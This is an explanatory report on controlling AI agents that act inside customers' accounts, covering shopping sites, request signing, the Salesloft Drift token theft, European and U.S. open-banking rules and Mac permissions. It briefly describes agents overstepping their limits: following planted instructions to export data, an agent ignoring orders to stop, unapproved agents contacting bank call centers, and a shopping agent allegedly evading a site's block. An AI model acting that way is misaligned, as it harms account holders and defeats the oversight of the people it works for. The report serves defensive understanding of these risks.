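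A shop can respond more narrowly by requiring extra proof at checkout, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, which interrupts only the step with serious consequences. But unless the shop can detect agents reliably, customers who do their own shopping also have to enter codes. An emailed code may not stop an agent that can read the customer's mail, as Comet's assistant did in Brave's demonstration.

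Blocking an agent can also shut out the person using it. People in China ran into this in December 2025, when ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, previewed its Doubao phone assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant read the screen and tapped through other companies' apps, using permissions built into the phone's software. Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out or warning of an unusual login environment, and that Alibaba's shopping and payment apps and some banking apps were also restricting them. A user who is logged out of WeChat loses access to messages and payments as well as the agent.

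ByteDance soon disabled the assistant's control of WeChat, then restricted its use in financial apps, some games and tasks that earn rewards. The companies that run these apps could cite fraud and account security, but Alibaba and WeChat's owner, Tencent, also compete with ByteDance in AI. Restricting Doubao, like blocking Comet, could therefore serve both safety and commercial interests. The outcome differed because the apps' restrictions worked well enough that ByteDance withdrew part of its product within days, while Perplexity allegedly got around Amazon's block in a day.

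An API key avoids much of this trouble. The key is a credential that identifies the calling program, usually alongside a token for the customer whose account it uses. The server can now count the two kinds of request separately:

h ≤ q₁ and g ≤ q₂

If the agent misbehaves, the provider can lower q₂ to zero or cancel the agent's credentials, while the customer can keep shopping in the browser.

This works only if the provider offers an API. Amazon has one for affiliates, who earn commissions by sending it customers, but its terms forbid apps that copy the functions of Amazon's own shopping app, according to Educated Guesswork. A customer who wants an independent agent to shop there therefore has little choice but to use one that clicks. If the August ruling stands, withholding an API will be less effective at keeping agents out, and those that still come will click through the site, where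 Amazon can do least to limit them separately.

Shopify, which provides the software behind many online shops, has tried to restrict buying agents without banning them. It added a notice to its merchants' robots.txt files, which list what automated visitors may do. Agents that buy on a person's behalf must include a step for human review, and Shopify directs their developers to its checkout technology, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. However, a program can ignore the file.

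### Web Bot Auth: signing each request

A website could also treat an agent separately if the agent's requests carried a reliable label. The `User-Agent` line isn't reliable, because any program can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare helped to develop, uses a cryptographic signature instead. Cloudflare is a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The method works like this:

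1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software assembles a short text that includes the name of the destination website, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It signs this text with the private key.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, the details that were signed and the address of the operator's website.
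4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature. It also checks that the signature is meant for this website and hasn't expired.
5. If everything matches, the shop knows which operator's key signed the request, and can allow it, slow it down or refuse it.

The added lines look roughly like this, with invented names and the long values shortened:

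```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1790000000;expires=1790000060;
    keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

Here, `@authority` stands for the name of the destination website, and the signature is valid for 60 seconds. Write m for the signed text, k for the private key and K for the public key:

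signature = Sign(k, m)

The shop accepts the signature only if Verify(K, m, signature) is true. Someone without k can't feasibly produce a valid signature for a new m. They could copy an old signature and resend it to the same website, so signatures expire quickly. The operator can also add a random value that the shop accepts only once.

For an agent inside a customer's session, the signature gives the shop something it lacked before. The cookie identifies the customer and the signature identifies the agent's operator, so the shop can refuse the signed requests and continue to serve the customer's unsigned ones. It could also let the agent fill a cart but not check out. Write R(u), as before, for everything user u can do when logged in, and W(a) for everything the website permits agent a to do. The signed agent's authority is then:

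GUI agent that signs its requests: R(u) ∩ W(a)

An API agent with a token has authority of the same form. The website's server enforces W(a), so the limit holds even if the agent is hijacked.

Several large companies adopted Web Bot Auth in 2025. OpenAI signed the requests of ChatGPT agent, its browser agent at the time. Cloudflare and Akamai, which filter traffic for other companies' websites, check signatures for their customers. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare began working with Visa and Mastercard in October 2025 on systems based on Web Bot Auth that help shops distinguish legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. Amazon's cloud division added Web Bot Auth to a remote browser it rents to agent developers, so that their agents would run into fewer of the puzzles websites use to block bots.

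A valid signature identifies the operator but doesn't show that the customer asked for the purchase or that the agent understood the customer's instructions. A hijacked agent's requests also carry valid signatures. In the example above, the signature doesn't cover the contents of the cart, although the underlying method lets the operator include a digest of the request's contents.

The method is also easier to use with agents that run on the developer's servers. OpenAI, for example, can keep the private key for its cloud browser there. Comet runs on customers' computers, and if every copy contained the same private key, somebody would eventually extract it and sign requests in Perplexity's name. Perplexity could instead give each installation its own key or sign each request on its servers, but both require more work. The browser would also have to sign only the assistant's requests, so that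 the shop could still recognize the customer's own clicks.

The greatest limitation is that signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request may come from a person, an ordinary browser or an agent whose developer prefers not to identify it. Perplexity already had a simple way to identify Comet's assistant but chose not to use it. Doing so would have let Amazon block the assistant. A signature would make the identification harder to forge, but it wouldn't give Perplexity any more reason to provide it.

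Websites can give developers a reason to sign their agents' requests. A shop could promise signed agents fewer CAPTCHAs or a higher request limit, and a developer whose agent often gets blocked might accept. But if a shop refuses all shopping agents, an honest developer who signs loses access, while a less honest one can leave its agent unsigned so that it still looks like a customer. The shop then has to search its unsigned traffic for agents by their timing and pointer movements, and it will sometimes block a customer by mistake.

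## The Salesloft Drift breach: API tokens, logs and revocation

Amazon's server had no sure way to tell an agent's clicks from a customer's. An API gives the provider more control. Each agent or app presents a token that the provider can recognize, log and cancel while the customer's own login keeps working. This control was tested in August 2025, when attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product for companies' websites, to copy those companies' records from Salesforce, which stores customer and sales data.

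People, not an AI agent, caused the breach by stealing the tokens and querying Salesforce with scripts. The case still applies to agents because a server gives the same access to any person or program that presents the token. An agent that misunderstood its task or followed planted instructions could have sent the same queries with the same token.

### How one vendor's breach reached its customers

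Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software. When a company connected Drift to Salesforce, Drift received OAuth tokens and kept them so it could work without anyone logging in again. According to findings by the security company Mandiant, published on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. In September 2025, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the Amazon environment.

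Mandiant dates the whole intrusion from March 22 to September 5, about five and a half months. The known theft from Salesforce lasted from August 8 to at least August 18, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the attack (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, 12 days after their first known use.

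The number of victims is less certain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) says the attacker may have accessed the data of "a small number" of customers. These statements can both be true, since Salesforce has more than 100,000 customers, but the 700 may include organizations that lost no data. Okta, which sells identity software, reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that the attacker also tried to access its Salesforce account with a stolen token and failed.

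Most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app in Salesforce. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that the tokens were on Salesloft's side of the connection, so each customer's Salesforce data was only as safe as Salesloft's cloud. For each customer c, write u(c) for the Salesforce user whose rights Drift borrowed and s(c) for the scopes it held. The data and operations exposed by one breach at the vendor are then:

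Exposure = the union, over every customer c, of R(u(c)) ∩ P(s(c))

A narrow scope reduces each customer's exposure, but the vendor's combined access still grows with every company that connects. On August 9, the attacker used tokens from Drift's email product to read email from what Google calls a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The narrow grant limited the tokens to accounts specifically connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't use them to open other mailboxes at the same company.

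### An export in 202 seconds

The most detailed record comes from Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift on its website and Salesforce for customer support. Its investigators reconstructed the attacker's requests almost to the second:

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| August 12, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record in the account |
| August 13, 19:33 | Read how support cases are structured and ran a first broad query on them |
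| August 14 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up the API's usage limits |
| August 16, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| August 17, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the text of the cases |
| August 17, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job |

The attacker counted the cases with a one-line query:

```
SELECT COUNT() FROM Case
```

The attacker exported the cases in 202 seconds using Salesforce's Bulk API, which is for moving large amounts of data. A program submits one query as a job, and the server prepares all matching records for download, so the attacker didn't have to request the cases one by one. A thief with a stolen session could also have worked quickly, because Salesforce users can export whole reports.

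The requests in the table are also the best available evidence of what the token permitted. The token let its holder see what kinds of record Cloudflare kept, read details of its users and export its support cases in bulk. A chatbot that passes on inquiries may need to create a case or look up a contact, but probably doesn't need to export every case. Cloudflare advises companies to give such apps only the access they need and never to connect them through an administrator's account.

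The attacker was mainly looking for more credentials. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them.

Deleting the export job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare's team worked out what had happened from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues likewise found that deleting jobs hadn't affected the logs. A victim could use a query log to identify the kinds of records the attacker requested, and often the fields, and so decide which customers to warn. A recording of a GUI agent's screen would be harder to search for this information.

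Query logs don't preserve the results, though. Salesforce told the tax software company Avalara that its logs couldn't recreate exactly what the attacker had seen, according to Avalara's *Updated information regarding a security update for Salesloft Drift*. Records can change after a query, so rerunning it may give a different result. Avalara could still establish that the searches had reached business contacts, support cases and billing items, but not attached files.

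### Who can cancel a token

OAuth usually involves two tokens. An access token accompanies each request and often expires within hours. A refresh token lasts longer, and the app exchanges it for a new access token when the old one expires. The attacker took both kinds, so anyone who wanted to end the access had to cancel both. Three parties could do so:

1. The vendor can cancel its own app's tokens for every customer. Salesloft replaced the central keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens.
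2. The provider can refuse the app altogether. On August 28, at 04:09 UTC, Salesforce disabled Drift's connection for all its customers at once.
3. A customer can cut off its own connection without waiting for the others. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens after learning of the problem on August 23. Cloudflare disabled the Salesforce user account that Drift had used.

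Revocation can take effect on the next request if the server looks up each token. Some servers check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a revoked access token may keep working until it expires.

Salesloft couldn't revoke every credential itself. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys that they managed themselves. These customers had to revoke each key in the service that issued it.

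The slowest part of the response was finding out which tokens to revoke. The attacker stole Cloudflare's data three days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, and Cloudflare learned of the attack three days after the revocation. Salesloft at first believed that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens only after confirming on August 28 that the attacker had stolen them too.

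Salesloft had also asked administrators on August 20 to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, a step that gave Drift new tokens. By Mandiant's dates, the intrusion lasted another 16 days. Customers who reconnected were giving new tokens to a system that nobody had yet shown to be secure, whether or not the attacker took any of them.

Cutting off an app also stops its legitimate work. Later on August 28, Salesforce disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's products, although Salesloft had no evidence that attackers had misused any product but Drift. Salesloft's users could still make calls and book meetings, but their activity no longer appeared in Salesforce, and changes to sales records no longer synced between the two systems. Salesforce restored everything except Drift on September 7. Drift was still barred in February 2026, according to IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026).

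Revoking the tokens can't recover the stolen data or cancel other credentials in that data. Cory Michal, head of security at the software company AppOmni, told IT Brew that keys copied from customers' records remain valid until each customer replaces them. In January 2026, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands, which press reports linked to data from the Drift theft.

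### Ending a session instead

Using a GUI doesn't avoid the danger of one vendor holding access to many customers' accounts. If a vendor of GUI agents had kept logged-in sessions for the same 700 companies in its cloud, a thief who copied the session cookies could have done whatever the logged-in users could, with no token scope to limit them.

It would also make the cleanup harder. Each company would have to find the account its agent used and sign it out on every device, including those of any employee who shared it, because some services leave existing sessions open after a password change. If the agent's vendor had stored the password, the company would also have to change it, or the thief could log in again.

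The provider could force everyone to log in again, but to end only the agents' sessions, it would have to identify them, the same problem Amazon faced. The vendor could delete its copies of the cookies, but the thief's copies would still work.

Giving the agent its own account avoids much of this difficulty, because an administrator can disable that account without logging anyone else out. Ping Identity's *Computer-Using Agents (CUAs)* (2025) warns that GUI agents often rely on shared accounts and long-lived sessions, whereas API agents have narrow permissions and short-lived tokens. Ping Identity sells software for managing such credentials, and its comparison describes API access at its best. In the Drift breach, the attacker could use the API tokens for days.

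### Making a stolen token less useful

The simplest protection is an earlier expiry date. Write L for the time left before a stolen access token expires and D for the time until somebody revokes it. Then:

Time a stolen access token works = min(L, D)

If the thief also has the refresh token, L no longer matters, because the thief can keep requesting new access tokens. A server can limit this by issuing a new refresh token at each use and cancelling the old one. If the app and the thief both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails and alerts the server to the theft.

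Even a ten-minute token would have lasted long enough for the export from Cloudflare. Its expiry would have interrupted the five days of preparation, but a thief who knows Salesforce well could skip most of that work.

A provider can also check where a request comes from. Okta accepted Drift's requests only from approved network addresses, so the stolen token didn't work from the attacker's address. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop about a "short burst of attempts" from outside the approved range. Few companies take this precaution, because they have to collect and maintain a list of addresses for every vendor, and many online services don't offer the setting.

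Sender-constrained tokens work only for the holder they were issued to. Okta recommends a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the agent's software signs each request with a private key, as with Web Bot Auth. With DPoP, the server that issues the access token also ties it to the matching public key, so the provider accepts the token only with a signature made with that private key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it. The protection is much weaker if the vendor stores the keys beside the tokens, because a thief who breaks in can take both. It may also fail if an attacker controls the vendor's running software and can use it to sign requests.

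In June 2026, an attacker gained that kind of control at Klue, which gathers information about its customers' competitors. The attacker used a forgotten credential from an abandoned prototype to push an update that collected customers' tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). The tokens connected Klue to services including Salesforce, Google Drive and Slack. Salesforce again cut off the whole app. A similar theft from Gainsight, another vendor, affected more than 200 Salesforce accounts in November 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026).

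Address checks and sender-constrained tokens don't stop a hijacked agent, because it sends its requests from the usual address and signs them with the right key. Limiting what the token permits is useful, such as with a scope that lets the agent read one case at a time but not export cases in bulk.

Companies also need a quick way to tell one another that a token is no longer safe. The OpenID Foundation, a standards organization, is developing the Interoperability Profile for Secure Identity in the Enterprise (IPSIE), a common set of security features for business software. It includes shared signals, which are security alerts sent between applications, and a standard way to revoke tokens. With both in place, Salesloft could have alerted every connected service on August 20, and each could have revoked Drift's tokens automatically.

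Okta helped start this work and sells products that use such standards, so it has an interest in promoting them. Shared signals also don't help with a compromise that nobody has detected. On August 20, Salesloft thought the problem affected only Salesforce customers, and an automatic alert based on that belief could have left the Drift Email tokens working.

### Whose name is in the log

A log entry shows that a request arrived with a valid credential, but not who decided to send it. In the Drift breach, thieves sent requests using Drift's credentials. Investigators distinguished these from Drift's own requests mainly by their network addresses and the names their software reported. Salesloft published the addresses Drift used and told companies to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect.

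Microsoft (2026) found that such activity often looked the same as an app's normal work. Its security software now shows which app made a request to Salesforce and which scopes that app holds. The feature requires Event Monitoring, part of a Salesforce package called Shield, so a company without it has less information to use in an investigation.

A log that accurately names the user and the app may still mislead a reviewer. In another campaign that Microsoft describes, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to authorize a malicious app disguised as Salesforce's Data Loader. The app then made requests on the employees' behalf. A reviewer who saw an employee's name and an approved app in the log could wrongly conclude that the employee had wanted the data.

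AI agents make this problem more common because they often act under a user's name even when nobody has stolen anything. Suppose an employee named Dana has an agent that can read support cases, and a log shows that somebody exported them all. What the log can tell a reviewer depends on how the agent identifies itself:

| What happened | Agent shares Dana's identity | Agent has its own identity | Its token is also sender-constrained |
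|---|---|---|---|
| Dana exported the cases | "Dana" | "Dana" | "Dana" |
| The agent did so at her request | "Dana" | "Agent, for Dana" | "Agent, for Dana" |
| The agent followed planted instructions | "Dana" | "Agent, for Dana" | "Agent, for Dana" |
| A thief used the agent's token | "Dana" | "Agent, for Dana" | The server refuses, unless the thief can also use the key |

A separate identity for the agent protects Dana from blame for requests she didn't send, and lets an administrator disable the agent without locking her out. OAuth tokens can already identify both the user and the software acting for that user. If all of Dana's agents shared one identity, a reviewer couldn't tell which one exported the cases. If every short task had its own identity, the administrator could cancel a single task, but would have many more identities to manage. Microsoft already warns that companies rarely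 remove apps they created for temporary use, so those apps keep their permissions.

Even if the agent has a separate identity, a reviewer can't use it to tell an export that Dana requested from one that an attacker induced, because the agent sends the same request in both cases. The reviewer needs a record of what Dana asked for or approved, linked to the request and stored where the agent can't change it. If Dana asked for a summary of one case and the log shows an export of every case, the agent exceeded its task. If she approved the export without reading the prompt, the record will show her approval but not whether she understood what she was approving.

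## Bank account access: from shared passwords to regulated APIs

Long before AI agents, many budgeting apps and accounting programs read their customers' bank accounts by signing in to the bank's website with the customer's password, much as a GUI agent works inside a customer's session. Regulators in Europe and the United States have since tried to move this software to APIs. The European rules also cover what happens when a bank's API fails and the software has to use the website instead.

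### A budgeting app with the customer's password

An account aggregator collects a person's account information from several banks in one place. In screen scraping, the customer types their bank username and password into a budgeting app, and the aggregator behind the app stores them. The aggregator's program signs in to the bank's website and copies the balance and transactions from the page. It may repeat this every night.

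The app only needs to read the account, but the password gives it R(u), everything the customer can do at the bank. That may include paying a stranger or changing the customer's postal address. The customer can't make the password read-only or give it an expiry date. Changing the password cuts off every service that uses it. A thief who breaks into the aggregator gets working logins for many banks.

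When a budgeting app logs in with a customer's password, the bank has to guess whether a person typed it. The bank might notice thousands of customers signing in from the same few servers and block those servers, which also breaks the app for customers who want it. Scraping is also fragile, because a script that reads the balance from one place on a page fails when the bank redesigns the page.

### Certificates and consent in Europe

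The European Union regulated this access through the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015). Article 67 gives customers a right to use services that read their online payment accounts, and allows those services to act only with the customer's "explicit consent". The technical rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), most of which has applied since September 14, 2019.

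The rules separate two roles. An account information service reads accounts, and a payment initiation service sends payment orders. For a budgeting app that reads an account through an API, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The company behind the app registers with a national regulator and obtains a qualified certificate, a digital credential that states its registration number, its permitted roles and the regulator's name.
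2. The customer chooses which accounts the app may read. The app identifies itself to the bank with the certificate and asks the bank to start authentication.
3. The customer passes strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.
4. The bank sends the data for the chosen accounts.
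5. The app can return without the customer up to four times in 24 hours, unless the bank and customer agree to more. For balances and the last 90 days of transactions, the bank has to ask for strong authentication again only after 180 days.

Unlike a Web Bot Auth signature, a certificate also shows what a regulator has allowed the company to do, so a company registered only to read accounts can't present itself as a payment service. But the certificate identifies only the company, not the program or agent within it that initiated the request.

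The bank's server can't enforce every part of the customer's consent. The regulation requires the app's company to have mechanisms that limit it to the accounts the customer chose. It also prohibits banks from creating "obstacles" for apps, which may include additional checks of the customer's consent. The bank therefore has limited freedom to ask customers to confirm what they agreed to. This protects apps from a bank that wants to discourage customers from using them, but it removes a chance to catch an app that has overstated its permission.

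A limit on what data may be used for is even harder for a server to enforce. If a customer lets an app read transactions to draw up a budget, the bank receives the same request whether the company uses them for that budget or to sell loans. A scope can stop software from obtaining data, but only an audit or an investigation can show what the company did with data it was allowed to obtain.

### A code for one payment

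Payments have a stronger check, called dynamic linking. When a customer approves an online payment with strong authentication, the bank has to show them the amount and the payee, and the resulting code works only for that combination:

Bank accepts the code only if (amount, payee) received = (amount, payee) approved

If a customer approves a €25 payment to a hotel and faulty or hijacked software then changes the amount to €2,500 or substitutes another payee, the payment fails. Under Article 5 of the regulation, "any change to the amount or the payee" invalidates the code, which also works only once.

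This rule applies on the bank's website as well as through its API. A GUI agent signed in to a European bank can fill in a transfer, but it can't complete one that needs a new code sent to the customer's separate phone for approval. Dynamic linking is therefore stronger than a confirmation prompt on the site, which the agent can click through. The protection is weaker if the agent also controls the phone, and it depends on the customer reading the amount and payee before approving.

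Banks may skip strong authentication for some payments. One exemption covers payments of up to €30. Depending on which limit the bank uses, it applies until the total since the last strong authentication would pass €100 or until the customer has made five such payments in a row. A customer's account can therefore lose at most €100 or €150 under this exemption before strong authentication is required again. Other exemptions cover payments to payees on a list the customer has approved and transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank. An agent that moved a customer's savings into their current account by mistake might therefore never trigger an authentication request.

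### When the service has to use the website

Under the European rules, a bank can give third-party software access through the customer's web interface instead of building a dedicated interface, which in practice means an API. A bank that builds an API normally also has to let third parties fall back on the website when the API goes down unexpectedly or works less well than the website, until the bank fixes it. The API is presumed to be down if five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds.

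A service that uses the fallback must meet conditions that didn't apply to older scrapers. The bank must be able to identify it. It may access and store data only for the service the customer requested, and it must log the data it accesses. It must also inform the bank and, if the national regulator asks, hand over the logs and justify its use of the website.

| | Shared password | API | Identified fallback |
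|---|---|---|---|
| How the bank recognizes the service | It has to guess | By the service's certificate | The service has to be identifiable |
| What the service can reach | Whatever the customer can | Data or payment functions that match its role | Potentially whatever the customer can |
| What keeps the service to its purpose | The service's own restraint | The law, and partly the bank's server | The law, with logs for the regulator |

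The fallback makes access through a GUI easier to review, but does little to limit what the service can see. The regulation restricts what the service may access, but doesn't require the website to hide everything else. The service also produces the logs, so a dishonest one could leave out whatever it shouldn't have read. A bank could compare those logs with its own record of the pages it served.

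A bank can be exempted from providing the fallback if its API meets the performance rules, has been tested to the satisfaction of the services that use it, has been widely used for at least three months, and has had its problems fixed promptly. This exemption was added to the technical standards after the European Banking Authority (EBA) submitted its draft, according to the EBA's *Final report on guidelines on the exemption to the fall back*. A bank loses the exemption if it fails the performance conditions for more than two consecutive weeks, and then has at most two months to set up the fallback.

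### The rules that will replace PSD2

The EU has agreed on a two-part successor: a third directive (PSD3) and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR) that will apply directly in every member state. The political agreement dates from November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, which lists stronger open banking (the sharing of account access with outside services) among the reform's aims. The Council published the agreed texts on April 23, 2026. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on May 5 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

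That still left final votes, signature and publication. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that the PSR takes effect 20 days after publication, but most of it applies only 21 months later, so services will work under the current rules until at least early 2028. The EU's law database still listed the existing Payment Services Directive as in force in September 2026. The PSR will also strengthen banks' duty to monitor transactions and tie customers' refunds to failures in that monitoring, which gives banks more reason to question unusual payments, whether a person or an agent sends them.

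### An American rule on hold

The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalized its Personal Financial Data Rights rule in October 2024 to implement Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. When a customer authorizes a third party, the rule requires the bank to share the customer's data with it through an interface built for software. The bank can't let third parties use the customer's own login to access that interface. Third parties may collect only the data they reasonably need for the service the customer requested, and they must renew the authorization every year. The CFPB wanted to move the industry away from screen scraping but did not ban it.

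None of these duties is currently enforceable. On October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsidered it. The judge found that the banks challenging the rule were likely to win on several claims, according to Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025). On March 30, 2026, the Sixth Circuit paused related appeals to wait for a new rule. Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB’s open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026) reports that the banking groups argued the CFPB had already conceded the existing rule was unlawful. The original first deadline, April 1, 2026, passed with the rule still blocked, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026).

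The Trump administration was reviewing a replacement open-banking rule in early August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). Until a new rule takes effect, American banks and apps rely mainly on contracts and voluntary standards. The most important standard, which replaces shared passwords with tokens, comes from the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry body whose members include banks, aggregators and apps.

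### Whether the APIs work

The voluntary move to APIs is well advanced. FDX's *Call for Input* (2026) counts more than 114 million customer accounts connected through APIs that follow its standard. FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) reports that a majority of North American data-sharing connections have moved to such APIs. These are FDX's own figures, and they measure adoption, not how often connections fail or whether apps get all the data they need.

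In Europe, banks have to publish quarterly statistics on the availability and performance of both their API and their website. This allows a direct comparison of the two routes, but availability can hide many failed connections. Suppose an API is available 99.5% of the time, and 80% of customers complete the bank's login steps:

Share of attempts that succeed = 0.995 × 0.80 ≈ 80%

Raising availability to 100% would gain less than half a percentage point, while a simpler login might gain far more. The five-request test for outages counts only unanswered requests, so an API that quickly returns an error message each time would pass, although the bank could still be breaking the rule that its API must perform as well as its website.

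Apps also lose customers when access has to be renewed. The EU originally required a new strong authentication after 90 days, and a 2022 amendment extended this to 180. If one customer in ten gave up at each renewal, an app would keep about 66% of its customers after two years under the 180-day rule, compared with 43% under the 90-day rule. A longer period is more convenient, but it also lets a forgotten app keep reading account data for longer. The amendment limits this risk by allowing the longer period only for access to balances and recent transactions.

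App developers have often complained that banks' APIs offered less than their websites. The regulation tries to prevent this by requiring banks to give account information services "the same information" that customers see, apart from sensitive payment data such as login credentials. That duty covers only payment accounts, so a bank can show a customer's mortgage or investments on its website but leave them out of the API. Developers may therefore still have a reason to scrape the website even when the API follows the rules.

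The regulation is less helpful for comparing fraud. A bank can skip strong authentication for payments it considers low-risk only if its fraud rate is no higher than a set reference rate. For credit transfers of up to €500, that limit is 0.005% of the value, or €5 in every €100,000. But a bank calculates its fraud rate across all its remote credit transfers, so meeting the limit doesn't show that payments through an API are safer than those made on the website.

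### The bank controls the API

Banks also compete with many of the apps that request their customers' data. If a bank's API is the only permitted way to get that data, the bank can make the API slow, leave out useful data or charge for access, and describe each decision as a security measure. Amazon was in a similar position when Perplexity wanted its agent to shop in Amazon's store, except that no law required Amazon to provide an API for shopping agents.

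The European rules limit this power. A regulator, not the bank, decides which companies can enter the market. Banks have to give authorized services free technical documentation and a place to test their software. The regulation lists forcing customers through the bank's own login page and demanding extra registrations as possible obstacles. The fallback also limits the bank's power, because a bank that neglects its API has to let competitors use its website.

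Fees have become the main dispute in the United States. The 2024 rule barred banks from charging third parties for access, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the CFPB is moving to lift that ban. Experts cited in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) say either banks or apps are likely to sue, depending on the fees the new rule allows.

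API fees could also affect safety. If a bank charged one cent per request, an app that checked an account four times a day would pay $14.60 a year for each account. A free budgeting app might not earn that much from a customer, and it would pay no fees if it scraped the account with the customer's password instead. Banks have costs to recover, but high API fees would give apps a financial reason to return to scraping, which is riskier.

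### AI agents bring the password back

Carpenter (2021) told Congress on behalf of FDX that wide use of its API would eventually end screen scraping. By 2026, banks were reporting a new kind of scraping, in which personal AI agents log in to a bank's website with the customer's credentials, according to FDX's recap of a July webinar on AI agents (FDX, 2026). Banks told FDX that this traffic is rising and is harder to detect than scraping from large cloud services. Some major AI developers have their models refuse such requests, but people can still use open-source tools to do this. FDX's *Agentic AI & Open Finance* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, the agent that ignored Summer Yue's orders to stop.

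In October 2026, Axios reported that large American banks had found unapproved agents in customers' accounts. One senior bank official said it was hard to distinguish an agent acting for a customer from one that had gone rogue, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Some agents had contacted call centers without specific permission. The Axios report relied on unnamed sources, according to Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, and doesn't establish how often agents exceeded their instructions.

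Several banks responded by blocking agents or limiting them to reading. Wells Fargo and Citi have also told customers they are responsible for mistakes by agents they let into their accounts, according to Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026). The same article quotes the investor David Sacks, who argues that most of this activity is customers sharing their credentials rather than a cyberattack. He supports read-only access as an interim step and cites American Express, whose customers can connect their accounts to Meta's agent Muse through an authorized link that they can limit and revoke.

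FDX's consultation on agents, which drew 30 written submissions, found more agreement on the problems than on solutions. One group thought existing contracts and registration already make an agent's operator accountable. Another wanted a new signal to show which agent acted, or who operated it. Participants also suggested finer controls than today's OAuth scopes. Nishant Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, argued that API security was built on the assumption that software is predictable, which may not hold for agents.

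Consent is harder when the software's purpose can change during a conversation. A budgeting app usually requests data for one service, but a customer might tell an agent to "sort out my finances". FDX also notes that customers might let agents complete the consent process for them. A bank's consent screen would then have the same weakness as a site confirmation, unless the bank can require a step that only the customer can take.

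The biggest difference is that most of these services only read data, while agents also act. Europe has regulated payment initiation, but FDX reports that, outside special partnerships, most North American banks haven't built ways for third parties to make changes for customers. A customer there can often give a budgeting app a read-only token, but may have only their password to give an agent that needs to pay a bill from the same account.

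## Apple's 2026 Mac permissions: limits placed beneath the screen

If a bank offers no API for paying bills, a customer who wants an agent to pay them has to let it use the website, where the bank can hardly tell the agent from the customer. The customer's computer can also limit the agent. On a Mac, an agent needs the operating system's permission to click in other apps or open protected files, so macOS can block these actions even if the agent has decided to take them. In November 2026, Apple began testing new controls in macOS 27.3 that let users choose which apps an agent may control and which protected folders it may open.

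### One setting for every app

In macOS 27.2, a single setting called Device Control and Data Access covers nearly everything a GUI agent might need. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Apple's list of what the setting permits, which includes viewing and sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app. A user who wants an agent to rename photos through the Photos app has to allow all of this.

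Full Disk Access is a separate permission for files. It suits backup and security software, which has to copy or scan the whole disk. Apple warns in its support article *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* that an app with this permission can read, change, delete and export messages, emails, photos and the data of the Mac's other users, all without asking.

The same article lists "Browse As You on Websites" among the powers that come with Full Disk Access. The likely reason is that browsers keep session cookies on the disk. An app with permission to read files can copy those cookies and use them to act in the user's logged-in accounts, such as email or shopping.

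### The dispute over Meta's Muse app

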